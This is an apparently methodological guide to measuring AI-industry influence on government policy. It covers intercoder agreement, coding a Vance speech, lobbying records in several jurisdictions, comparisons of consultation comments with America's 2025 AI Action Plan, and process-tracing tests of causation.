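Before discussing their answers, the two coders had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, some but not all of the same ones in 44, and none of the same ones in 35. Exact matches were hard to reach because each coder could choose several labels from a list of 27. The 35 articles with no overlap are more concerning, since both coders had worked on the same project.

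The pairs then settled their differences by discussion, and dropped labels when one coder thought the evidence too thin. In one case, a coder had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and Helsing, a German defence startup, as economic coercion of the German government, and the other had not. The team narrowed that label to explicit threats and removed the annotation. This is a reasonable way to reach a final set of labels, but the result depends on who takes part in the discussion, and here everyone belonged to the team. An outside coder, preferably one who likes the AI industry, would be a harder test of the labels.

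Forum records should be easier to code, because narratives are easier to see than mechanisms. A coder can tell from a speech whether the speaker complains about red tape, but to mark "ethics washing" the coder has to know whether the company meant what it promised.

Raw agreement can also flatter the coders, because two people will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

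Suppose two people code 20 statements for the "red tape" narrative. They both say yes to 6 and no to 10, and on the other 4, each says yes to two that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the statements. Since each said yes to 8 of the 20, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which is moderate. It helps to calculate kappa separately for each narrative, since coders may agree well on "red tape" but poorly on "national interest".

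### Leaving room for the other side

The coding sheet for a forum should include codes for calls for binding rules and warnings about harm as well as for industry's arguments. Otherwise, the record will contain only industry's side. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of texts by AI executives, similarly coded passages both for and against the doctrine and calculated the balance within each text.

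The record of tone also needs a middle category. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of how African governments present AI, rates tone as enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", which means treating AI as a development tool that needs managing. It puts leaders' and ministers' speeches and statements in a separate category. One of its three groups, "Development Champions", presents AI mainly as a source of growth and pays little attention to risk. A minister who praises AI in farming and promises to supervise it would count as instrumental, and isn't really repeating industry's message.

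*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches in 33 parliaments, of which 19,411 were candidates for being about AI and 5,317 dealt with AI and work. It separates the share of all speeches that mention AI, the share that concern AI and work, and the share of AI speeches that concern work. A forum record can likewise report first the share of statements that concern regulation, and then the share of those that call for less of it. If nine in ten statements at a technology week are about data centres and skills, the few on regulation may all favour light rules and still show little about the event.

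### Coding the Vance speech

The table shows which of the eleven narratives apply to the main statements about rules, industry and workers in Vance's speech. One person did the coding, and a second coder would classify some statements differently.

| Starts at | Statement | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it takes off | Regulation stifles innovation |
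| 1:53 | He likes the conference's "deregulatory flavor" | Red tape |
| 2:38 | AI leaders who talk about replacing workers "miss the point" | None; criticises industry leaders |
| 4:09 | An open regulatory environment brought America its AI investment | Competitiveness |
| 5:06 | America won't accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its tech firms | National interest |
| 5:33 | EU rules on online content keep adults from opinions | Rules threaten freedoms |
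| 6:09 | The EU's data-protection law means "endless legal compliance costs" for small firms | Red tape |
| 9:01 | When a "massive incumbent" wants safety rules, ask who benefits | Disputed |
| 13:32 | American workers will have a seat at the table | None; speaks for workers |
| 14:56 | Safety concerns remain, "but focus matters" | Wait until the technology matures |

Vance's speech is a very clear example of an official voicing industry's narrative. It contains six of the eleven narratives and meets both parts of the definition of a government adopting industry's framing, since Vance repeats arguments that many companies make and belittles the alternative as "hand-wringing about safety".

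One coder could file the disputed row under "regulation stifles innovation", because it gives governments a reason to refuse safety rules. Another could call it hostile to industry, because Vance accuses big companies of seeking rules for their own benefit. Both readings are sound, so the sheet needs two columns, one for the speaker's position on rules and one for the speaker's attitude to the companies. Vance's position on rules is consistent throughout, but his attitude to the companies is mixed, since he defends American firms against Europe while suspecting the largest of them.

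That mixture counts against the idea that he was reading out an industry script. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed the speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technology without asking first. A politician can hold that view without any help from OpenAI. Vance also told the audience that the administration was already writing an action plan to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", so the speech announced a direction American policy had taken before the summit. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. If the speech had an effect, it was more likely on European governments, and the direct pressure on them would have come from another government rather than from industry.

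Simple software, at least, isn't ready to replace human coders here. Roll Call's page runs several automatic sentiment scorers on each passage. Where Vance says overregulation could prevent a new industrial revolution, one scorer gives "very positive" and another "slightly negative". A topic classifier labels his opening line about AI safety and AI opportunity as education. Counting words also fails, because Vance uses the word "safety" five times but never to support a safety rule.

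Distinctive wording is a better clue to an argument's source than common wording. Many speakers at technology events praise innovation, so a match on that word is weak evidence. But Vance promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers", and "little tech" is unusual enough to search for in earlier letters, submissions and campaign material from companies and investors. A match would still need a date showing that it came before the speech, and preferably evidence of a meeting. The AI-corrected copy of the speech changes "little tech" to "small tech".

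## Reading lobbying and meeting records

Official records can sometimes show whether a company was in contact with a government before ministers repeated its argument. American lobbying reports list spending but not meeting dates. The European Union and the United Kingdom publish records of some officials' meetings. India has no law requiring lobbyists to register, so researchers there rely mostly on information requests.

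### What American filings contain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to file a report every quarter. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client. A company reports its total lobbying spending, its lobbyists' names, the issues and bills they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted. It doesn't have to state which side it took, whom it met and when, or how much it spent on each issue.

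The Act is poorly suited to tracking lobbying at forums. It does not count a public speech as a lobbying contact, so a company need not report what its chief executive says on stage. It also exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client, a group that will usually include the chief executive. It covers only contacts with American officials, so a company need not report a private talk with a foreign minister at a summit.

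Some companies give much more detail in their lobbying reports than others. The computer-industry entry in OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright, but no bills. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers April to June 2026, lists twelve bills by number.

| Field | Anthropic's entry, April to June 2026 | What it leaves open |
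|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1.97 million | How much went on any one issue |
| Issue areas | Seven, including defence, energy, health and labour | Which mattered most to the company |
| Specific issues | Twelve numbered bills, the defence and budget bills, and one export rule | Whether the company was for or against each |
| Bodies contacted | Both houses of Congress, the White House, Commerce and the Treasury | Which officials, on what day, about which issue |
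| Lobbyists | Seven names | Who attended which meeting |

The amount comes from *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, a compilation of these filings by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics.

The only rule in the filing is the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on the rule that spring, but it doesn't show whether they wanted it restored, replaced or dropped. They may not have raised it with Commerce, because the form lists issues and government bodies separately, without matching them. The rule also appears under computing, science and defence, so counting entries would triple its apparent importance.

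In its filing for the previous quarter, January to March, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million and listed the same rule, but only three numbered bills and no contact with Commerce or the Treasury. Any contact with Commerce that it had to report in the first half of the year therefore probably came after March. A meeting in April and one in June would look identical in the filing, so a reader couldn't tell whether the contact came before or after a forum held in May.

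The earlier filing also gives the former government jobs of three newly listed lobbyists. One was the White House's liaison with the Senate until January 2025. The later filing leaves the space for former jobs blank for all seven lobbyists, so someone who read only that filing would not learn about these jobs.

### American totals

Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology firm. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These figures cover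 lobbying on every subject, which for Meta includes much besides AI.

Groups that compile lobbying data can report different totals for the same companies. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to only $4.4 million. Fees to outside firms may explain the difference. OpenAI, for instance, reported $1.02 million of its own in early 2026 and also paid the lobbying firm Miller Strategies, according to the Revolving Door Project, another watchdog. Adding an outside firm's report to the company's own can count the same money twice, so researchers should note which reports a total includes.

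Totals for all AI-related lobbying are larger and harder to interpret. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. But some of their clients were opponents of AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants strong copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year. An association of composers and music publishers paid more than Anthropic or Apple did.

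Lobbying counts also depend on which topics are classed as AI. In *Generative Influence*, published by the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. That figure includes people who lobby on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and someone who lobbies for a road-haulage firm may have no interest in rules for chatbots.

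Federal filings also leave out lobbying of state governments, although many American AI bills start in the states. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) used records from New York's ethics commission, where Anthropic first registered in July 2025. Election spending by AI-linked groups appears in separate records.

### The European Union's register

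Companies that lobby the EU's institutions declare an annual lobbying budget in its Transparency Register. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with another campaign group, Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the register's weaknesses. The register is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for a false entry. Companies declare their spending in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999. Each updates its entry once a year on a date it chooses, so any total mixes different periods. Since 2021, charities and other non-commercial groups have declared only their overall budgets, so the register can't show how much industry's critics spend on lobbying.

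The digital industry declared spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying as of October 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Meta declared the most, at €10 million, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). LobbyControl's 2026 figure of €73 million can't be compared with these totals because it covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each. Their combined budget has risen by 58% since 2020.

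LobbyControl worries most about companies that declare too little. Yet when it and its partner complained about suspicious entries in 2025, only €2.5 million of the resulting €47.7 million in corrections was added to entries. The rest was reductions or deletions. The groups drop entries that look implausibly high, so this doesn't refute their worry about large firms. But a raw total taken from the register could easily be too high.

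Commissioners and their close advisers also publish their meetings with lobbyists. Of the advisers' meetings in 2025, 40% were with companies, 29% with business associations and 16% with non-governmental organisations (NGOs), according to figures from the news service Table.media that LobbyControl cites. Companies and trade associations make up a little under half of the register's entries and NGOs about a quarter, so business has a larger share of the meetings than of the register. The NGOs' share of meetings was 22% under the previous Commission. The new Commission took office promising to simplify rules, and it may have preferred to meet people who agreed.

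### Britain and India

British departments publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with a few words on the purpose of each. The lobbying register, created under a 2014 Act, is much narrower. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients. A company's own staff don't have to register, even if they meet ministers often, and the register doesn't record spending.

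Freedom-of-information requests can fill some of the gaps. In April 2025, someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the papers behind five meetings listed by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. DSIT released some of them about eight weeks later as *FOI2025-00300*. The requester's list had only "Meta" for one meeting, but the titles of the papers show that Kyle met Nick Clegg, then one of the company's top executives. The release also includes a briefing for a roundtable on AI regulation with Google, Amazon Web Services and others. A briefing can show what officials planned to tell companies, but the release has no readout, the official note of what people discussed, so it doesn't show how the companies replied.

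In India, the Right to Information Act of 2005 lets citizens ask a ministry for records such as attendance lists, minutes and correspondence, and the ministry normally has 30 days to answer. It can withhold trade secrets and material given in commercial confidence, and it can withhold cabinet papers until the government has decided the matter. The Act covers only existing records, so if officials took no minutes of a roundtable, the ministry has none to release. A researcher should request several kinds of document at once (the invitation, the list of attendees, the briefing, any follow-up emails) and keep any refusal letter, because the exemption it cites may reveal that a document exists.

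### Influence that leaves no filing

A company can also influence a government without contacting an official. Wei and colleagues gave an early systematic account of how AI companies do this. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with two current or former congressional staffers, five academics or researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations in the US, the EU and Britain. Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and picked those most relevant to AI policy.

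| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning officials that regulation would hand China victory in an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefing events |
| Academic funding | 10 | Paying for university laboratories or advisory posts |
| Control of information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
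| Media | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

American lobbying filings cover only part of the advocacy row and don't directly cover any of the others. Giving a grant to a laboratory isn't a lobbying contact, and neither is withholding test results, so companies don't have to report either one in these filings.

In the interviews, one expert pointed out that a speaking invitation can work as a gift that falls below the limits in ethics rules. Another described industry workshops for officials on which AI risks matter most. Wei and colleagues also note that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Coding speeches can therefore mislead, since a company that calls for rules on stage may be lobbying against them.

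One interviewee thought an apparent industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel" because governments tend to defer to it. LobbyControl gives a European example, a 2024 open letter called "EU needs AI" that claimed to represent European businesses. It found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. A researcher who coded each signature as a separate company's opinion would have overcounted the independent opinions.

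The counts in the table show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The interviewers supplied the list of channels, which probably raised some of the counts. They also invited nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, although such people would know most about what the companies do. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, a finding that summaries of the study tend to leave out.

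Later work has broadened the research more than it has strengthened the evidence. The taxonomy by Birhane and colleagues adds categories for ways of getting around existing laws, but it relies on news reports, and Leach studied public hearings. None of this research is based on direct observation of private meetings, so a researcher still has to look for those meetings in each case.

### Misreading the records

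Lobbying budgets show at most what companies hope for, though campaign groups often treat spending as a sign of success. LobbyControl writes that rising budgets show that companies regard lobbying "as a worthwhile investment that is paying off". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but that doesn't show whether it got what it wanted on export controls, one of the subjects its lobbyists worked on. Spending can also rise in response to trouble. POGO links the rise in the third quarter to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. If threatened companies spend more, heavy lobbying will often accompany strict proposals, and a simple correlation will make lobbying look useless or even harmful to the companies that pay for it.

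Counts of lobbying meetings are misleading when they don't include what each meeting was about. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025. AI regulation came up frequently, but the same companies were also fighting the EU's competition rules for large platforms, so the number of meetings on the AI Act must be smaller. Even when a subject is given, it may be listed only as "AI". A single meeting about a draft clause, held a week before the clause changed, would be better evidence of influence than many courtesy calls.

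Meetings on the margins of a forum are the easiest to miss. A minister may talk to a company's chief executive in a corridor, and officials may not count that as a meeting. At an international summit, a company may meet ministers from a dozen governments, each with its own disclosure rules, so the host's records won't contain most of the conversations. It helps to search each government's meeting lists for the fortnight around the event and check them against companies' posts and photographs. Information requests should cover the briefing pack for the whole trip as well as the minutes of particular meetings, because officials usually write briefings beforehand and may never write up a corridor conversation.

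## Comparing consultation submissions with the final rule

Lobbying records show that a company contacted a government but seldom show what it wanted. Consultations, in which a government formally invites written views on a proposed policy, provide some of this missing information. Companies put their requests in writing, and researchers can compare them with the text the government later publishes.

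American federal agencies leave the best material for this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final rule. A researcher can then:

1. split the proposed rule into single obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report;
2. list each submitter's requests, with the date and exact wording;
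3. match each request to the obligation it concerns;
4. compare that obligation with the final text, and mark the request as adopted, partly adopted, rejected or already in the draft.

Comparing submissions with the final rule can overstate a group's influence if support for text already in the draft is counted as a successful request. Suppose a draft requires an outside test every year and exempts small firms. A company asks for a test every two years and praises the exemption, while a charity asks the agency to publish the results. The final rule requires a test every two years, keeps the exemption and leaves out publication. The company got the one change it requested, and the charity did not. Counting the exemption as a second success for the company would double its apparent influence.

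### Rules change without comments

Agencies rewrite their drafts heavily, so some requests will match the final rule by chance. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey argues that researchers should compare individual obligations because these specify what people must, must not or may do.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) compares 12,243 obligations proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency with the final rules, and matches 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to the obligations they addressed. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. When obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

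A researcher who looks only at the clauses a company complained about will find many changes, but about half of the other clauses changed too. It helps to calculate the rate of change for both groups before crediting anyone with the changes.

Software can do part of this work. Fan and Yao's AI model matched comments to obligations about as well as people did, with a kappa of 0.82. But the program that compared the wording of drafts and final rules couldn't reliably distinguish editorial fixes from changes in the duty, so people had to read the clauses.

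### What commenters bring to AI consultations

Companies could use consultations to swamp officials with technical material that nobody else can match, which researchers call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in American consultations on AI.

The team searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. Each of the 40 had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, as well as near-identical letters and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group.

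The team then used AI models to find the sources that each comment cited and sort them into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites. For comments of equal length, the table shows how many sources of each type a group cited for every one that a business cited. A dash means the difference could have been due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
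|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | – | – |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | – |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | – | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Tran and colleagues summarise this as universities, government bodies and civil society bringing more research and more law than companies do. For law, the difference is clear only for civil society groups and trade associations. Trade associations often represent the same companies, so a firm can submit a comment full of web links and leave the legal argument to its association. Counting firms alone therefore understates what industry supplies.

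Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Of 779 organisations, 38 made more than half of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, which contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion section that businesses refer most often to their own research. When businesses did cite themselves, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

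Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means of information capture. They stress "alone" because companies also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

The conclusion is reasonable, but citations are a poor measure of a company's main advantage, which is its unpublished knowledge. If an engineer describes from experience how a model fails but cites nothing, that counts as no evidence in the study, though an official might find the description more useful than twenty journal articles. The study also has no data on outcomes, because many of the consultations haven't produced a regulation. It describes the evidence officials received but can't show which of it they used.

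### Whether agencies favour business

Studies of other kinds of regulation have measured outcomes. According to Fan and Yao, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that business commenters, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules. Some earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage.

Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues, Love also found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. A company cited throughout an agency's explanation of a rule may therefore have lost most of its arguments.

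Love's result and the Yackees' can both be true, since an agency could reject two thirds of the comments it cites and still favour business in the remaining third. Tran and colleagues' findings are compatible with both, since commenters who supply less evidence may still get more of what they want, perhaps because they have other ways to reach officials.

Groups can also influence a rule after the agency has read the comments, by lobbying the White House budget office, which reviews many federal rules. The comment file doesn't cover this stage. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

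The kind of request also affects whether an agency adopts it. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that comments asking only for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, while requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often. Fan and Yao found something similar in the EPA's rules. Among heavily discussed obligations, organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of those the agency only reworded, but on 57% of those it changed in substance. Fan and Yao had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a list of adopted requests should separate clearer wording from lighter duties, because a company can win many clarifications without getting the rule it wanted.

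### The AI Action Plan

No binding federal AI rule offers a good test of this method, but in 2025 the Trump administration ran a large consultation on its AI Action Plan. On 20 January Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and three days later he signed another that set a policy of AI "dominance" and ordered the plan. CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reproduces a government summary that gives both dates. The White House asked for comments on 6 February, and Vance gave his Paris speech on 11 February. The consultation closed on 15 March, and NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to*, lists 10,068 comments.

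The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, at an event hosted by a podcast and a technology forum. There was no draft to compare it with, so the best baseline is what the administration had already announced in the January orders and the Paris speech.

The table compares the plan with some of the main requests from three submitters. OpenAI's requests come from its letter (OpenAI, 2025). Those from Anthropic and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) come from *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper on the comments (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025).

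| Submitter | Request | Already announced? | In the July plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work with developers on a purely voluntary basis | In part: Trump had revoked Biden's order | Yes |
| OpenAI | Shield developers from state AI laws | No | In part: states with "burdensome" rules could lose federal AI money |
| OpenAI | Check foreign models for back doors and malign influence | In part: Vance warned of foreign infiltration but proposed no checks | Yes |
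| OpenAI | Spread American AI to friendly countries | Yes | Yes, and in an executive order |
| OpenAI | Keep the AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers of countries, with more in the top tier | No | No |
| OpenAI | Protect AI training on copyrighted works | No | No |
| OpenAI | Speed up permits for AI infrastructure | In part: Vance spoke of building power plants | Yes, and in an executive order |
| Anthropic | Require safety tests if evidence shows critical national-security risks | No | No: testing stays voluntary |
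| Anthropic | Keep a federal body that can evaluate models | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Tighten export controls on chips | In part: Vance promised to keep AI from adversaries | In part: better enforcement |
| EFF | Let the public comment before agencies buy AI systems | No | No |
| EFF | Require civil rights audits | No | No |

OpenAI got four of its seven requests and part of a fifth, but the administration had already announced all four, at least in part. The plan only makes recommendations, though IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that the three executive orders issued with it bind federal agencies. Those orders dealt with data centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI". Vance had raised all three themes in Paris, and OpenAI didn't ask for the third in its letter.

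The similar language in the letter and the plan is also weak evidence of influence. OpenAI's letter opens by quoting the January order and then a speech by Vance. The plan's introduction, which Ernest Chiang reposted with its footnotes, cites the same order and speech. A text-matching program would find the two documents similar, but both borrowed from the government.

Two rows leave room for influence from the comments. On state laws, the administration had announced nothing, and OpenAI asked for protection from what it called a "patchwork of regulations". Google, Meta and several venture capital firms asked for the same, so any influence wasn't OpenAI's alone. Industry also got less than it wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in its letter that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, and Congress had just left such a provision out of its budget law. The Washington Examiner's *Trump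 rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* quotes the weaker substitute, advice that federal money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules.

The row on foreign models is the closest match. OpenAI suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" for companies, and proposed evaluating foreign models for back doors and malign influence. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made it industry's main point of contact, and assigned it to look for back doors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI. The July plan repeated that task. Security officials also often discuss back doors, so the idea may not have come from OpenAI. This match is worth following up by requesting the department's drafts from March to June and searching the other published comments for the same phrases.

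Requests from smaller submitters can match the plan just as specifically. The venture capital firm True Ventures asked for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where organisations would pool warnings about cyberattacks, and the plan includes one with that name. Banks and other industries already had such centres, so several people could have thought of it independently.

OpenAI's unsuccessful requests also belong in the comparison. It wanted to keep the AI Diffusion Rule in modified form, but the Commerce Department moved to rescind it two months after the letter. The plan has no recommendation on copyright, although OpenAI had argued that without fair use the AI race was "effectively over". OpenAI used the same letter to criticise the option that the British government preferred in its own copyright consultation. A researcher studying British policy would miss this criticism by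 reading only the British submissions.

One would expect EFF's two rejections if industry had captured the process, but also if the administration had disagreed with EFF from the start.

This evidence doesn't rule out that the companies influenced the January order. OpenAI wrote that most of its proposals came from its Economic Blueprint, an earlier policy paper, so it had been arguing for them before the consultation. Meeting and lobbying records might show whether OpenAI argued for the order in December.

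### Mass campaigns

Most of the 10,068 comments on the plan came from individuals, and IAPP counted some 755 from organisations. Raw counts are therefore a poor guide to what organised groups wanted. Category labels can also mislead. Carvão and colleagues used an AI model to sort the comments, and 9,318 ended up under "civil society", which included private individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. That figure is far higher than the number of public interest groups that commented.

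Some letters were nearly identical. Tran and colleagues print two, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both writers call themselves "an everyday American" and attack OpenAI and Google for seeking exceptions to copyright law. Tran and colleagues dropped such duplicates, partly because earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

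Excluding mass letter campaigns makes sense in a study of citations, but in a study of influence it would remove mainly industry's critics. *Public Pressure*, a chapter of a study of millions of comments on draft American rules, covers who organises these campaigns, and the study's *Conclusion* reports that public interest groups sponsor the overwhelming majority. Each campaign should get one row in the table, like any other submitter, with the number of letters beside it.

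Some comments don't fit the method. Carvão and colleagues found 463 that contained no detailed policy recommendations but strongly opposed the way companies were developing AI, often because the writers saw training on creative works as theft. A table of requests would leave out these objections.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that agencies post comments and identity information inconsistently, so users of the official websites may also be wrong about who submitted a comment or how many people commented.

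### Missing submissions

Six days after the deadline for comments on the AI Action Plan, the government had received 8,755 comments and published none of them, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Some submitters had released their own, so a comparison made that month would have covered only organisations that wanted publicity. The full set appeared on 24 April.

Even a full set of submissions omits what companies prefer to keep private. OpenAI's letter carries a standard notice that it contains no confidential business information and that the government may reuse its contents without attribution. A company with a confidential argument would have to make it elsewhere, probably in a meeting. If officials copied a sentence from the letter, the plan wouldn't have to cite the source.

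Some governments don't publish every submission they receive. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions and published 447. It also held several roundtables, including three with ministers, but didn't release the names of the 64 people who attended those three. Canada doesn't publish submissions, for privacy reasons. Researchers can still request unpublished submissions, as Tran and colleagues did when they obtained 146 American comments through freedom-of-information requests.

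Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that any of the three governments they studied responded to the comments they received. In the American case, a 2024 consultation on AI models that anyone can download, 74% of commenters were individuals, 9% were firms, and 3% were business and trade associations. A government that ignores nearly everyone may ignore companies too, so a low adoption rate for the public's requests isn't by itself evidence that industry got what it wanted.

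### Requests that both sides make

When industry and its critics ask for the same policy, the policy's adoption shows little about who persuaded the government. Support for open AI models is an example. Meta and IBM asked for it in the Action Plan consultation, and Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute, put "open innovation" first among its four priorities. Anonymous individuals had also strongly supported open models in the 2024 consultation. The July plan encourages open models, but it would be wrong to record that as a win for Meta alone.

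Requests that divided the submitters are more informative than those they shared. Many companies wanted Washington to override state AI laws, while civil society groups tended to welcome local experiments, and the plan was closer to the companies' position. Among the companies, Anthropic was willing to accept mandatory tests for national-security risks, while OpenAI wanted cooperation to stay voluntary. The administration kept cooperation voluntary, as OpenAI wanted, but it had revoked Biden's order before either company wrote its letter.

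## Telling influence from coincidence

When a company's request turns up in a government's final text, the company may have persuaded the officials, or the officials may have wanted the same thing all along. Researchers use process tracing to tell these explanations apart within a single case. They write down the order of events and the documents they would expect under each explanation, then check the record.

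If a forum made a rule lighter, three things must be true:

- The message came before the change.
- The people who decided on the change heard the message.
- The text moved in the direction the message asked for.

Researchers can easily misdate a rule change. It happens on the day officials settle the clause, which may be weeks before they publish it. A speech counts as heard only if a minister or drafter was in the room or read a note about it. To show that the text changed, researchers also need an earlier draft, work programme or public promise for comparison.

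An internal document that links the message to the change would come close to proving the claim. An example would be an email in which a drafter says they deleted a clause because of points that companies raised at a roundtable. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* treats "smoking guns" like this, along with "confessions", as the typical evidence of process tracing. A confession is most convincing when it comes from someone who took part in the decision, because a lobbyist may claim credit to impress a client.

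If a draft written before the forum already contains the softer clause, the forum cannot have caused it, though earlier private talks could have.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence into four tests. The table applies them to a claim that a forum weakened a rule.

| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
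|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister repeats a company's phrase a week later | The claim becomes slightly more likely | The claim becomes slightly less likely |
| Hoop | A drafter heard the message before changing the clause | The claim survives | The claim is dead |
| Smoking gun | A drafting note gives the message as the reason | The claim is all but proved | The claim is somewhat weaker |
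| Doubly decisive | Complete drafts and minutes show what changed the clause, and when | The claim is proved and its rivals are dead | The claim is dead |

Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice. For AI policy, such evidence would require a government to have written everything down and released all of it.

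A 2019 addendum to Collier's article recommends Bayesian tools, which replace the four boxes with probabilities. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a technology week softened a draft rule, and then the minister repeats a company's phrase. A minister might do that 80% of the time after being persuaded, but 60% of the time anyway because such phrases are common. The researcher's estimate should therefore rise only to 36%.

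A drafting note that names the event is much stronger evidence. Officials seldom write such notes, so perhaps 20% of cases of real influence would leave one, compared with 1% of cases without it. Finding a note raises the probability of influence from 30% to 90%, while failing to find one lowers it only to 26%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a missing document is weak evidence against influence when a government keeps poor records, and stronger evidence when it keeps full minutes and releases them.

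### The three grades of finding

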